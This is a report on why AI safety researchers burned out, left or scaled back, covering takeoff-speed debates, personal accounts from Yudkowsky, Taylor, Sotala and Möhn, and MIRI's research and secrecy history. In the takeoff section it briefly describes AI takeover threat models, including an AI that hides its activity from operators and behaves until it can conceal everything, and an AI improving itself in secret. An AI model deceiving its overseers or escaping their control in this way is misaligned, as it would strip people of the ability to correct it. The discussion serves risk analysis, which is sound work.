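# Burnout, exit and disengagement among pessimistic AI safety researchers

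## What counts as burnout, exit and pessimism in AI safety

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In the most extreme case, people would lose control of these systems and humanity would die out. Many researchers think this extreme case is fairly likely. Some of them have left the field, cut back their work or stopped publishing, citing despair, exhaustion or loss of hope in their research.

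This report asks who left AI safety or withdrew from it because of despair or strain, and whether their leaving changed the balance of opinion among the remaining researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the organisation most associated with both pessimism about AI and "fast takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it within days or months. People who expected a fast takeoff may have given up more often than their colleagues did. If so, average opinion in the field would have drifted towards slower takeoffs without anyone changing their mind, an effect statisticians would call differential attrition. Checking for it requires clear definitions, because "burnout", "leaving" and "doom" each cover several things.

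### Burnout, depression and loss of hope

The World Health Organization (WHO) attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed (*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, 2019). Its three dimensions are exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO includes burnout in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) but does not class it as a medical condition. It applies the term only to work, so exhaustion from grief or raising children does not count.

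Depression is a medical condition that ICD-11 lists among the mood disorders, and it can affect every part of a person's life, whether or not they have a job. According to Healio's *WHO adds burnout to ICD-11* (2019), clinicians should also rule out adjustment disorder and disorders linked to stress, anxiety or fear before calling a case burnout. Nobody can rule out these conditions from a blog post or a resignation letter.

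WHO's definition of burnout fits AI safety awkwardly. A nurse who dreads the ward can usually escape that dread by quitting, but a researcher who dreads human extinction will still dread it in the next job. Distress caused by the forecast rather than the working conditions is therefore not burnout in WHO's sense, even if it ruins the working day.

Some people conclude that their research will not succeed in time. MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy update that the alignment field (researchers trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI also wrote that it would be "a mistake to give up", and it moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication. Its argument for the change does not depend on anyone being exhausted.

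A reasoned loss of hope can resemble burnout on two of the WHO's three dimensions. Someone who thinks a research programme is futile will sound cynical about it and will report achieving little, which may be accurate. The third dimension, exhaustion, does not follow from that belief, so it is the most useful sign of burnout to look for in a first-person account.

People ordinarily use "burnout" more loosely than WHO does. In *My Model Of EA Burnout*, Strohl discusses burnout in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, from which AI safety has drawn many recruits. Strohl thinks it usually comes from long service to the values people think they should have, at the expense of the values they do have. That may be a good theory of what causes burnout, but a survey respondent with Strohl's idea in mind and one with WHO's will mean different things when they report it.

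### Four kinds of withdrawal

Leaving the field means stopping work on AI safety in any role. Changing post or role means leaving an employer, or a kind of work such as technical research, but continuing to work on AI safety in another form. Scaling back means staying in the field but working less, including by taking a sabbatical or sick leave. Stopping publication means continuing to work but releasing little or nothing, by choice or because the employer requires secrecy.

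Paul Christiano's career shows how counting departures from employers can overstate exits from AI safety. According to Filan (2021), he went from a doctorate in learning theory to OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds that he was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 he was head of the Alignment Research Center and had just joined OpenAI's board. A count of departures would include him at least twice, though all of these jobs were in AI safety.

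One person can also pass through several kinds of withdrawal. Suppose a researcher takes three months of sick leave, then resigns from a company to join a nonprofit, then publishes nothing for two years because the nonprofit keeps its work private. A list that treats each of these as an exit would show three, even though the researcher still works in the field.

Different kinds of exit also affect the apparent balance of opinion differently. Researchers who change employers still argue in public and answer surveys. Those who stop publishing may answer surveys but drop out of the written debate, so opinion in that debate could appear to shift even though the workforce has not changed. Lists compiled from farewell posts and press reports will also miss people who leave the field without announcing it, so even a list that counts too many exits may omit real ones.

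### p(doom), timelines and takeoff

A pessimist, in the sense that matters here, is a researcher who puts a high probability on AI catastrophe or thinks current safety research very unlikely to prevent it. Neither opinion settles how soon the catastrophe would come or how suddenly. Researchers keep three beliefs apart:

- p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
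- Timelines are how soon someone expects AI that matches or exceeds people at most work.
- Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and the dispute is about how long that passage lasts.

Even p(doom) can mean several things. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* charts probabilities that Christiano gave in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. He gave another 9% to most humans dying in some other way around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, which brings the total for most humans dying to 20%. He also gave 15% to other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. The 22%, 9% and 15% add up to 46%, his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His p(doom) that year was 11%, 20%, 22%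 or 46%, depending on the definition of doom.

People with very different timelines can be similarly alarmed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that the situation is serious enough to require a plan and that civilisation does not have one.

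People with short timelines can also feel very little alarm. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are unworried about extinction now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) within a few years, but expect it to change the physical world slowly. They think AI will take over scientists' intellectual work, and that research will speed up modestly or continue at its old pace. She adds that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder kind of AGI in mind.

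Writers in this debate use "slow" to mean different things. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes the definitions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers mostly use "slow" for what Bostrom called moderate. In Cotra's slow case, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

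### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's picture

The debate over how fast AI will take off predates most of the field. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Hanson expected a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution. Ten years later, in *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) also argued for a gradual takeoff, but on a much shorter timeline, and proposed a way to test the claim.

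Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history by a wide margin.

Christiano's main reason is that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a technology before anybody builds the full one. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy, so economic output should show the change before the full version exists. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement is about what happens before powerful AGI exists, and that "lots of people in the AI safety community" strongly opposed his view.

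There is some historical support for expecting the longer doubling first. AI Impacts found that before world output doubled in a given number of years, it appears to have first doubled over a period four times as long, except between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates for such remote periods are rough.

A takeoff can pass the test for a slow takeoff and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a toy model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from twice human output to four times. Over the preceding four years, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output. With a little human growth added, that more than doubles the total, so the takeoff counts as slow.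 But two years before AI matches all human output, it produces only 11% as much, which a busy government might well ignore.

Yudkowsky rejected both the test and the view of growth behind it. In his exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he wrote that on his main view "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system counted as the latter.

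He did not dispute that weaker AI comes first, but he denied that AI with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. A nuclear pile just short of critical gives little useful power. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to behave until it can hide everything. Regulation and habit also keep weaker systems out of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gains little when most of the delay comes from approval. An AI that redesigns itself may also gain the remaining capability before anyone outside the laboratory notices.

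Much of the dispute was about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only slightly different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans are vastly more powerful, which looks like a precedent for a sudden jump in AI. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for technological usefulness, whereas AI developers are, and that progress tends to be smooth in whatever people are deliberately improving. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can yield abilities across a huge range of tasks at once. They can both be right. Whether developers find such a change before cruder systems have spread through the economy is an empirical question. Ordinary growth figures are little help in answering it in advance, since Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend until the end.

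Researchers who expect a slow takeoff can still be pessimists, though their view is easily mistaken for optimism. Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible. He told Patel that the risk over the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%, and that without a slowdown there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year.

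Christiano's view of takeoff may have changed since 2018. He now talked about a possible "rapid intelligence explosion", and superintelligence by late 2027 would leave little room for a four-year doubling to come first. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought the world Christiano described was close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. The 2023 figures are clearer evidence that someone can expect gradual change and still be pessimistic. Christiano gave a 22% chance of takeover and a 46% chance of irreversible failure about two years after he argued for gradual change in a debate with Yudkowsky.

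### The field from 2015 to 2022

A few dozen people worked on AI safety in 2015, and several hundred did by 2022. Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, the oldest of the organisations, in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to the dangers around 2003. A few groups were at universities, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. DeepMind and OpenAI built safety teams, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, the same year the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center appeared. A handful of funders, mainly Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work outside the companies. Most of the researchers knew of one another, and in the early years the departure of three or four could noticeably shrink a school of thought.

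### Five things to record about each case

A departure is evidence about despair, or about the mix of opinion, only as far as these facts are available:

1. The kind of withdrawal. Someone who went through several kinds gets several dates but counts as one person.
2. The stated reason, as the person gave it in public. If someone has mentioned only "personal reasons", the reason is unknown, and neither friends nor critics can fill it in.
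3. The person's risk view, with its wording and date. An employer's position is no substitute. MIRI noted in its 2024 update that its people had different levels of hope about technical research, and one of them, Lisa Thiergart, attached a dissent in favour of keeping a substantial focus on it.
4. The takeoff view on record, in terms definite enough to show whether "slow" meant years or decades. A high p(doom) or a former job at MIRI does not supply the answer, and for many people this entry will stay blank.
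5. What the person did next, which is often the only way to tell an exit from a change of post, and which may take a year or more to become clear.

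## Researchers' own accounts of stopping or slowing down

A few people who worked on AI safety have publicly explained why they stopped or slowed down. Most of them wrote on LessWrong or the EA Forum, websites where rationalists and effective altruists discuss AI. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of whether despair led anyone to leave, though hardly any mention takeoff.

### Yudkowsky's sabbatical

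In April 2022, in a post known as "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that he expected humanity to lose. Ten months later, a host of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless asked him what fighting to the end looked like. According to Bankless' *Full Transcript*, he answered that he was "on something of a sabbatical", which was why he had time for podcasts. He said that he had been doing this work for 20 years, that it had become clear "we were all going to die", and that he "felt kind of burned out". He added that he was older, was not in the best physical health, and might not have the stamina to fight very hard.

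The host recalled a 2018 interview and asked why Yudkowsky now sounded so much more pessimistic. Yudkowsky began his answer with 2015, when Elon Musk attended a conference on the risk of AI disaster and Yudkowsky hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the problem. The conference led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response because openness does not help when nobody knows how to build AI safely. He said he did his "crying late at night" then, and kept fighting until he ran out of approaches that suited his abilities. The remaining options would have required him to scale up his efforts in a way he had never managed. MIRI was also short of ideas. Most of its lines of research had not worked out, and it was saving its last large cryptocurrency donation until it found a useful way to spend it.

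Yudkowsky's description partly matches the WHO's definition of burnout, because he reports exhaustion and says that years of work achieved much less than he had hoped. But age and health could also explain why he slowed down. The timing is also evidence that despair alone didn't make him stop, since he dates his great disappointment to 2015 and kept working for years afterward. He says that during those years he used up his remaining ideas, and AI became powerful enough for him to say what he thought without baffling people.

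He was extremely pessimistic but still working. A good outcome, he said, "looks like me being wrong". He still had a little hope, and would have stopped fighting without it. He thought powerful AI could be three or fifteen years away, but did not really expect it to take fifty unless some catastrophe hit civilisation first.

He was much more definite about takeoff, predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people. As in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he described a sudden disaster in which an AI improves itself in secret and then everyone dies at once.

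Eliezer Yudkowsky did not know what he would do after his sabbatical. He might join Anthropic, or a smaller outfit such as Conjecture or Redwood Research, and look for something clever to do with current AI systems, or he might keep explaining why the problem is hard. He kept explaining, and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

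Yudkowsky therefore scaled back without leaving the field. His sabbatical meant some lost research hours for the fast-takeoff side, but it also meant that the public heard more from that side's best-known advocate.

### Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor chose a research job at MIRI over a job at Google and worked there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) describes a mental breakdown that she links to her time at MIRI. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and shared much of MIRI's social circle.

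In early 2017 many people around Taylor came to expect powerful AI sooner. At a conference in Asilomar, California, she gathered that a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. Leaders at MIRI and CFAR also shortened their timelines. Taylor disagreed, and she recalls "quite a lot of effort" to convince her that AGI was probably coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract.

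MIRI also became secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were told to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. Taylor wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, but people discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about the subject would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous.

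In October 2017 she had what she calls a psychotic break. It involved psychedelics, which she had taken as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression. She was still recovering in 2021. During the episode she believed she had destroyed significant parts of the world. She asks whether that was so surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post about AI forecasting could destroy the world.

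The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed this explanation in a comment under Taylor's post. He thought the main cause was a circle around a former head of MIRI, which he believed taught people to distrust institutions and encouraged them to take psychedelics. After speaking to the man, who disagreed, Alexander added an update saying they both accepted that several related breakdowns had occurred in one part of the social network around 2017, and that the man might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that some of the man's ideas had spread through the group and done harm.

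Two months later Taylor replied, in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that she had been taking psychedelics before she talked with this man at any length. She had also already sensed that people around her were acting harmfully, and was relieved to discuss it with him. She blamed much of what happened on the idea of an infohazard, which is information that people think too dangerous to spread. Her job at MIRI included thinking about AI strategy, which covered scenarios in which an AI tortures enormous numbers of people. She suggested that she could have coped with frightening material if she had been free to talk about it. But she also listed other influences on her state of mind, including a novel with a vivid hell in it, a psychotherapist's book about evil, and many conversations with friends.

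Soares, her manager at MIRI, wrote that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He also felt she had misconstrued him, and he remembered their conversations as full of misunderstandings. For example, when he said "we" must carry out some plan to make the future safe, he meant humanity, but she may have thought he meant MIRI. Another colleague, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, reported a very different experience but did not call hers false.

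Neither Alexander nor Soares denied that she broke down or that MIRI had these secrecy rules. The disagreement is about causes. Outsiders cannot settle it because psychedelics, lost sleep, alarming work, enforced silence and friends who distrusted the institution were all present in 2017, and their effects cannot be separated.

Taylor describes taking on more and more responsibility, until she believed that solving alignment was uniquely her job. Her strain seems to have come from giving her work too much importance, not from losing hope. In her post, she does not give a separate reason for leaving MIRI, a probability of catastrophe or a view on takeoff. She later did some work on AI forecasting, so she had not abandoned the subject.

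Her case is also evidence against the idea that strain mainly removes people with the most alarming forecasts. She expected AGI later than MIRI's leaders did, and part of her strain came from working among people who thought that opinion was dangerous. Her departure would have slightly shortened the average timeline inside MIRI. This is only one person's case, and it concerns timelines rather than takeoff. But an institution with a strong house view can wear out dissenters as well as believers, and losing dissenters shifts its average opinion in the opposite direction from losing believers.

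### Sotala and the relief of stopping

Kaj Sotala once hoped that AI would solve most of the world's problems, and he later realised that he had also hoped it would solve his own. He called himself a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. By 2009 he had decided that talking about these technologies was pointless without contributing to them, and he eventually spent several years trying to do research on AI strategy.

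Sotala (2024), in *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist*, recalls that he did not enjoy his AI safety work much or feel very good at it. He also found it depressing to think all day about how AI might destroy everything he cared about. He decided to stop until he felt better, and writes that the decision "by itself made me feel better".

This relief is good evidence that the work itself had been weighing on Sotala. He still thinks AI is more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia, so quitting did not require him to become more optimistic. The distress may come partly from how many hours a day someone spends thinking about the forecast, in which case a change of work can help even if the forecast stays the same.

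He blames AI for only part of it. Other things in his psychology and history, unrelated to transhumanism, were also making him anxious and depressed. The hope that AI would fix everything kept these feelings at bay for a while, but therapy and attention to his actual circumstances worked better. A poor fit with the job, an upsetting subject and older troubles all contributed, and he does not rank them.

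One reader thought the essay fitted a common pattern of people giving up on alignment and then rebuilding their beliefs around whatever helps their mental health. The essayist replied that he had only dropped a label that no longer described what he did. He said he still admired many transhumanist ideals and still thought AI was the most important thing in the near future.

The reader's suspicion matters even if it was wrong about Sotala, because if leaving changes what people believe, an essay written years later is poor evidence of what they believed when they left. Sotala does not say when he decided to stop. His comparison of dystopia and utopia is from 2024, and he does not give his view on takeoff at either time.

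### Funding, results and fit

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and gave up in March 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020), he says that his funding had run out, and that funding is the main requirement for independent research because it enables everything else. Fear of AI plays almost no part in his explanation.

Möhn started in 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University in Japan, where he ran experiments on interrupting AI systems that learn from rewards. He spent much of his first year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit, which turned him down. Christiano then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and he settled on a budget of $5,000 a month. When the money ended, he applied to two grant-making funds, and both rejected him. The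 AI Safety Camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself during the camp.

He blames himself for most of this. His results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to keep paying him, and he had not built relationships with people who could vouch for him. He knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers, and he had wasted time. He lived far from the places where researchers met and did not want to move, for family reasons.

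Möhn could have taken part-time work, filled the gaps in his knowledge and tried again, but he did not feel like it. He had spent four years doing "what I should do" without success and would now try what was fun. This fits Strohl's theory that burnout comes from serving the values people think they should have. Möhn does not call it burnout, though, and his complaint about research is mild. It left him full of doubt about whether his work was useful, whereas with software he could see whether it worked.

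In the comments on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he said he thought he would have carried on if he had had more funding, especially with a collaborator who knew more mathematics. He also wished he had found a patient mentor in 2016. After leaving, he considered studying for three months to qualify for machine learning jobs and returning to alignment later. But the pandemic had begun and he disliked risking his income, so he took a software job as soon as he could.

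Möhn's exit did not last long. A list of exits compiled in the spring of 2020 would have included him, but by October he was coordinating applications for the fifth AI Safety Camp, which he did until January 2021. His LessWrong profile now points to projects that he and his colleagues at Ashgro sponsor and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety, recommended in 2025.

Another man, commenting on Möhn's post, described a much longer break of about twelve years. He had become excited about existential risk on mailing lists around 2000, but mostly gave up in about 2004 or 2005 because he did not seem suited to alignment research. He kept reading about the subject, and working as a software engineer later gave him confidence. In 2017 he began writing about alignment as an unpaid hobby.

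These departures may be more typical than Yudkowsky's sabbatical or Taylor's breakdown. Linda Linsefors, who had just begun interviewing aspiring and early-career safety researchers, told Möhn that many people were probably where he had been. She made what she called a wild guess that most of them would quit after a few years unless someone created better support. Replying to someone who had not made it as a researcher, a commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* regretted that people often see training for AI safety as an all-or-nothing bet, and suggested helping to train others or giving feedback on their proposals. People who see it that way will leave the field in situations where others would change roles.

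Exits like these could still change the mix of opinion if funders preferred one view of AI to another. Nothing in Möhn's post suggests that this happened to him. He gives no p(doom) or view on takeoff, and he urges his readers to stay.

*From Passion to Depression and Pessimism*, an anonymous post on the EA Forum, expresses pessimism about effective altruism and the author's own prospects, though its title suggests someone worn down by gloomy forecasts. The author had left a good job and moved to another city for funded work, and then the main source of funding collapsed. The author says only that the work "resonated with the movement's principles", which could describe malaria prevention as well as AI safety, so the post cannot count as a case of a safety researcher leaving.

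### Self-doubt and guilt

Some people lose faith in their own contribution but stay in the field. One member of the AI team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) left at the end of 2025 after more than nine years, and described a recurring cycle in a 2026 essay. They would throw themselves into a grand plan, then realise after 6 to 18 months that they could achieve only a fraction of it and that the reasoning behind it had holes. They would hate themselves for two to four months, then start on a new plan. The plans included community building, forecasting, alignment research and grant-making. At one low point they took four months' leave to sort things out, without success.

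The author first thought of writing a goodbye message saying that they had failed to add value for years while everyone around them had managed to. In the message they actually sent, they expressed sincere belief in their colleagues' work. They doubted their own usefulness but thought fairly well of the field as a whole.

The author then worked on risk assessment at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Working in a small team made the job far easier, because a co-author was there when the author had doubts. But the cycle soon resumed. The author is also pessimistic about AI, seeing no plan that seems to match the size of the challenge and thinking that people have only a couple more chances to get it right. This pessimism made the author desperate to find a more useful job in AI safety, but never led to a plan to leave the field.

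Isolation seems to have mattered a great deal in three of these accounts. The former grant-maker had struggled through earlier writing projects alone. Möhn lived far from other researchers and wanted a mentor and a partner. Taylor had colleagues around her but was not supposed to ask them about their work. An isolated researcher with moderate views may be more likely to give up than a very pessimistic one with good colleagues, but three accounts are far too few to establish this.

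*Changing the world for the worse* adds guilt to the reasons for losing heart. Its author belonged to a circle that had supported and expanded AI safety work. In late 2022 an arms race was beginning between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders, like the author's circle, had drawn inspiration from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By the book's logic, such a race was about the worst thing that could happen. Believing that the safety movement helped start the race is a stronger reason to stop than believing that safety research is futile, because futile research can at least be regarded as harmless. This reason to stop doesn't depend on how fast someone expects AI to take off.

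### People who write nothing, and reasons that change

First-person accounts are good evidence of what someone felt and how they explain it. Sotala reports that he felt better after deciding to stop, and nobody is in a better position to know. They are much weaker evidence of causes, as the argument over Taylor's breakdown shows, and they do not show how common these experiences are.

Many people leave without giving a public account. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes someone who arrived at a summer residency already well connected in the field and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a conventional career and gave up some of their earlier safety work. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people also talked about AI safety over lunch, and residents went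 home to housemates who worked on AI. The story is public only because someone else wrote it down, and the resident might well tell it differently.

Others announce a departure and then withdraw. Mrinank Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye before "a period of quiet" and that the public interest surprised him. By contrast, several detailed accounts, including those by Taylor, Thomas Kwa and Abram Demski, come from MIRI, a small organization. Forum posts therefore overrepresent MIRI and people who like writing on forums.

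Speaking up can also be unpleasant, which may deter others with similar stories. Taylor had kept quiet for years, largely out of fear. Her post had more than 200 points on LessWrong before Alexander commented on it. By the time she wrote *Occupational Infohazards*, the post had dropped to 61 points and his comment had 382.

The reasons researchers give also change over time. Taylor wrote four years after the events, while Möhn wrote immediately and dated his later additions, which show how his explanation changed. In March 2020 he thought his biggest strategic mistake had been pursuing results and jobs instead of studying machine learning. By December he thought that doing projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would also have helped him build relationships. All three explanations are sensible, and each would have seemed definitive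 to someone who read the post when that explanation was the latest.

The accounts are least useful for learning what researchers believed about takeoff speed. Of the six people in the table below, only Yudkowsky said how fast he expected takeoff to be, and he did not leave. The others had no particular reason to mention it when explaining why the money ran out or why the work made them miserable. Finding out what they believed would require writings from before they left, and some of them may never have written any.

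### The cases compared

The table leaves out the anonymous EA Forum author, whose field is unclear, and people whose stories are known only secondhand or in part.

| Person | Withdrawal | Stated reasons | View of risk | View of takeoff | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Scaled back; on sabbatical in February 2023 | Felt burned out; expected doom; age and health; no avenues left | Saw no hopeful outcome unless he was wrong | Fast | Public writing and a book |
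| Taylor | Changed post; left MIRI in 2017 | None given for leaving; links her breakdown to secrecy and the content of the work | Thought alignment important; gave no probability | None stated; longer timelines than MIRI's leaders | Some AI forecasting |
| Sotala | Stopped AI strategy research; no date given | Poor fit; found the subject depressing | Dystopia likelier than utopia (in 2024) | None stated | Felt better; later work not stated |
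| Möhn | Left the field in March 2020 | Funding, results, gaps in knowledge, location | None stated | None stated | Software job; back in a supporting role by October 2020 |
| Commenter on Möhn's post | Mostly gave up around 2004–2005 | Did not feel cut out for research | Cared about existential risk; gave no probability | None stated | Returned in 2017 as a hobby |
| Former Open Philanthropy staff member | Took four months' leave; changed post at the end of 2025 | Felt unable to add value | No plan matches the challenge | None stated in the essay | Risk assessment at METR |

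## What MIRI's records show about staff, publications and morale

Readers can trace pessimism, belief in fast takeoff and withdrawal from research together at MIRI over many years. Its leaders put their views in writing, and its strategy posts, newsletters and tax filings show what the organisation did about them.

### The engineering push of 2017

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoner should handle problems such as predicting a world that contains the reasoner. It also had a smaller agenda on aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI scaled that agenda back in July 2017 because two researchers, Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, were leaving and a third, Andrew Critch, was taking leave.

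This was a heavy loss for such a small team. *Value alignment researchers*, a partial and undated list from after Soares became executive director in 2015, names five MIRI researchers besides Soares and Yudkowsky, including Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch. These three left or went on leave before MIRI adopted its secrecy policy, and more than three years before its leaders announced that they had lost hope in their main project.

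That project began the same year, from ideas that Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher Benya Fallenstein had developed. AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little until its answers improve, and nobody fully understands the systems that result. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI was looking for a different foundation that would let people understand and direct a powerful system from the start. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

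Soares wanted what he called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Infinity, for example, confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student can now learn to reason about it properly. Soares did not expect a usable product.

He considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, but he was hopeful about MIRI's new research. He wrote that nobody on the team expected it "to die soon", and some of them hoped it would eventually open a way into every basic alignment problem. The older work had needed a rare kind of mathematician, but the new work could use good engineers, so MIRI stopped requiring recruits to share its research taste so closely. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three more research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and gave six to eight hires by the end of 2019 as the most likely outcome.

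### Private by default

In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit.

One reason was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for an answer, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and he thought MIRI should publish such results widely. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it helped researchers discover the methods that can. Results like that could bring dangerous AI closer, and he thought it very hard to predict which kind MIRI would find.

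He also thought secrecy would help researchers work. They had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing up half-formed ideas took time and seemed to benefit few outsiders. Many other groups were already trying to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously, so MIRI would leave that to them.

This argument for secrecy does not depend on despair, and it gets weaker as timelines get shorter. If current methods are already close to producing AGI, a new theory has little time to make AI more capable, so secrecy prevents less harm. Soares made this point himself, but added that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

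Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get useful criticism and raise money, but to speed up the research overall. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the experiment was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences.

MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI later attributed the drop partly to its secrecy policy, and also to the cryptocurrency market, fewer matching offers and changes in when donors gave. Two months after the 2019 fundraiser, however, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then.

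MIRI also kept publishing. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy alongside several new technical posts. That same month, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant finished *Embedded Agency*, a widely read series on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined in 2018, said his own research would stay open.

### The leaders lose hope in the project

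In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He also thought that they had been moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and that they would do better to look for a project with a real chance of success.

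People can lose hope in a project without being worn out, and the same update contains signs that some at MIRI were not worn out. During the pandemic, many researchers had moved into shared houses in rural areas. MIRI wrote that it was "largely happy" with the new arrangements and that research there felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles. It counted the decision to abandon the 2017 directions among the results. Management wrote the update partly for donors, so it may be more positive than the staff were.

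Some staff left MIRI for different work because they were particularly suited to the abandoned research. Some stayed to try to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments. The update does not name the people who left or give their number. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen from other groups, so they did not expect to adopt a popular approach instead.

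In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It spent the next two years looking for better plans while supporting its existing research on a smaller scale. MIRI says that the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though it did not try to expand the team. MIRI also helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood Research and other safety groups.

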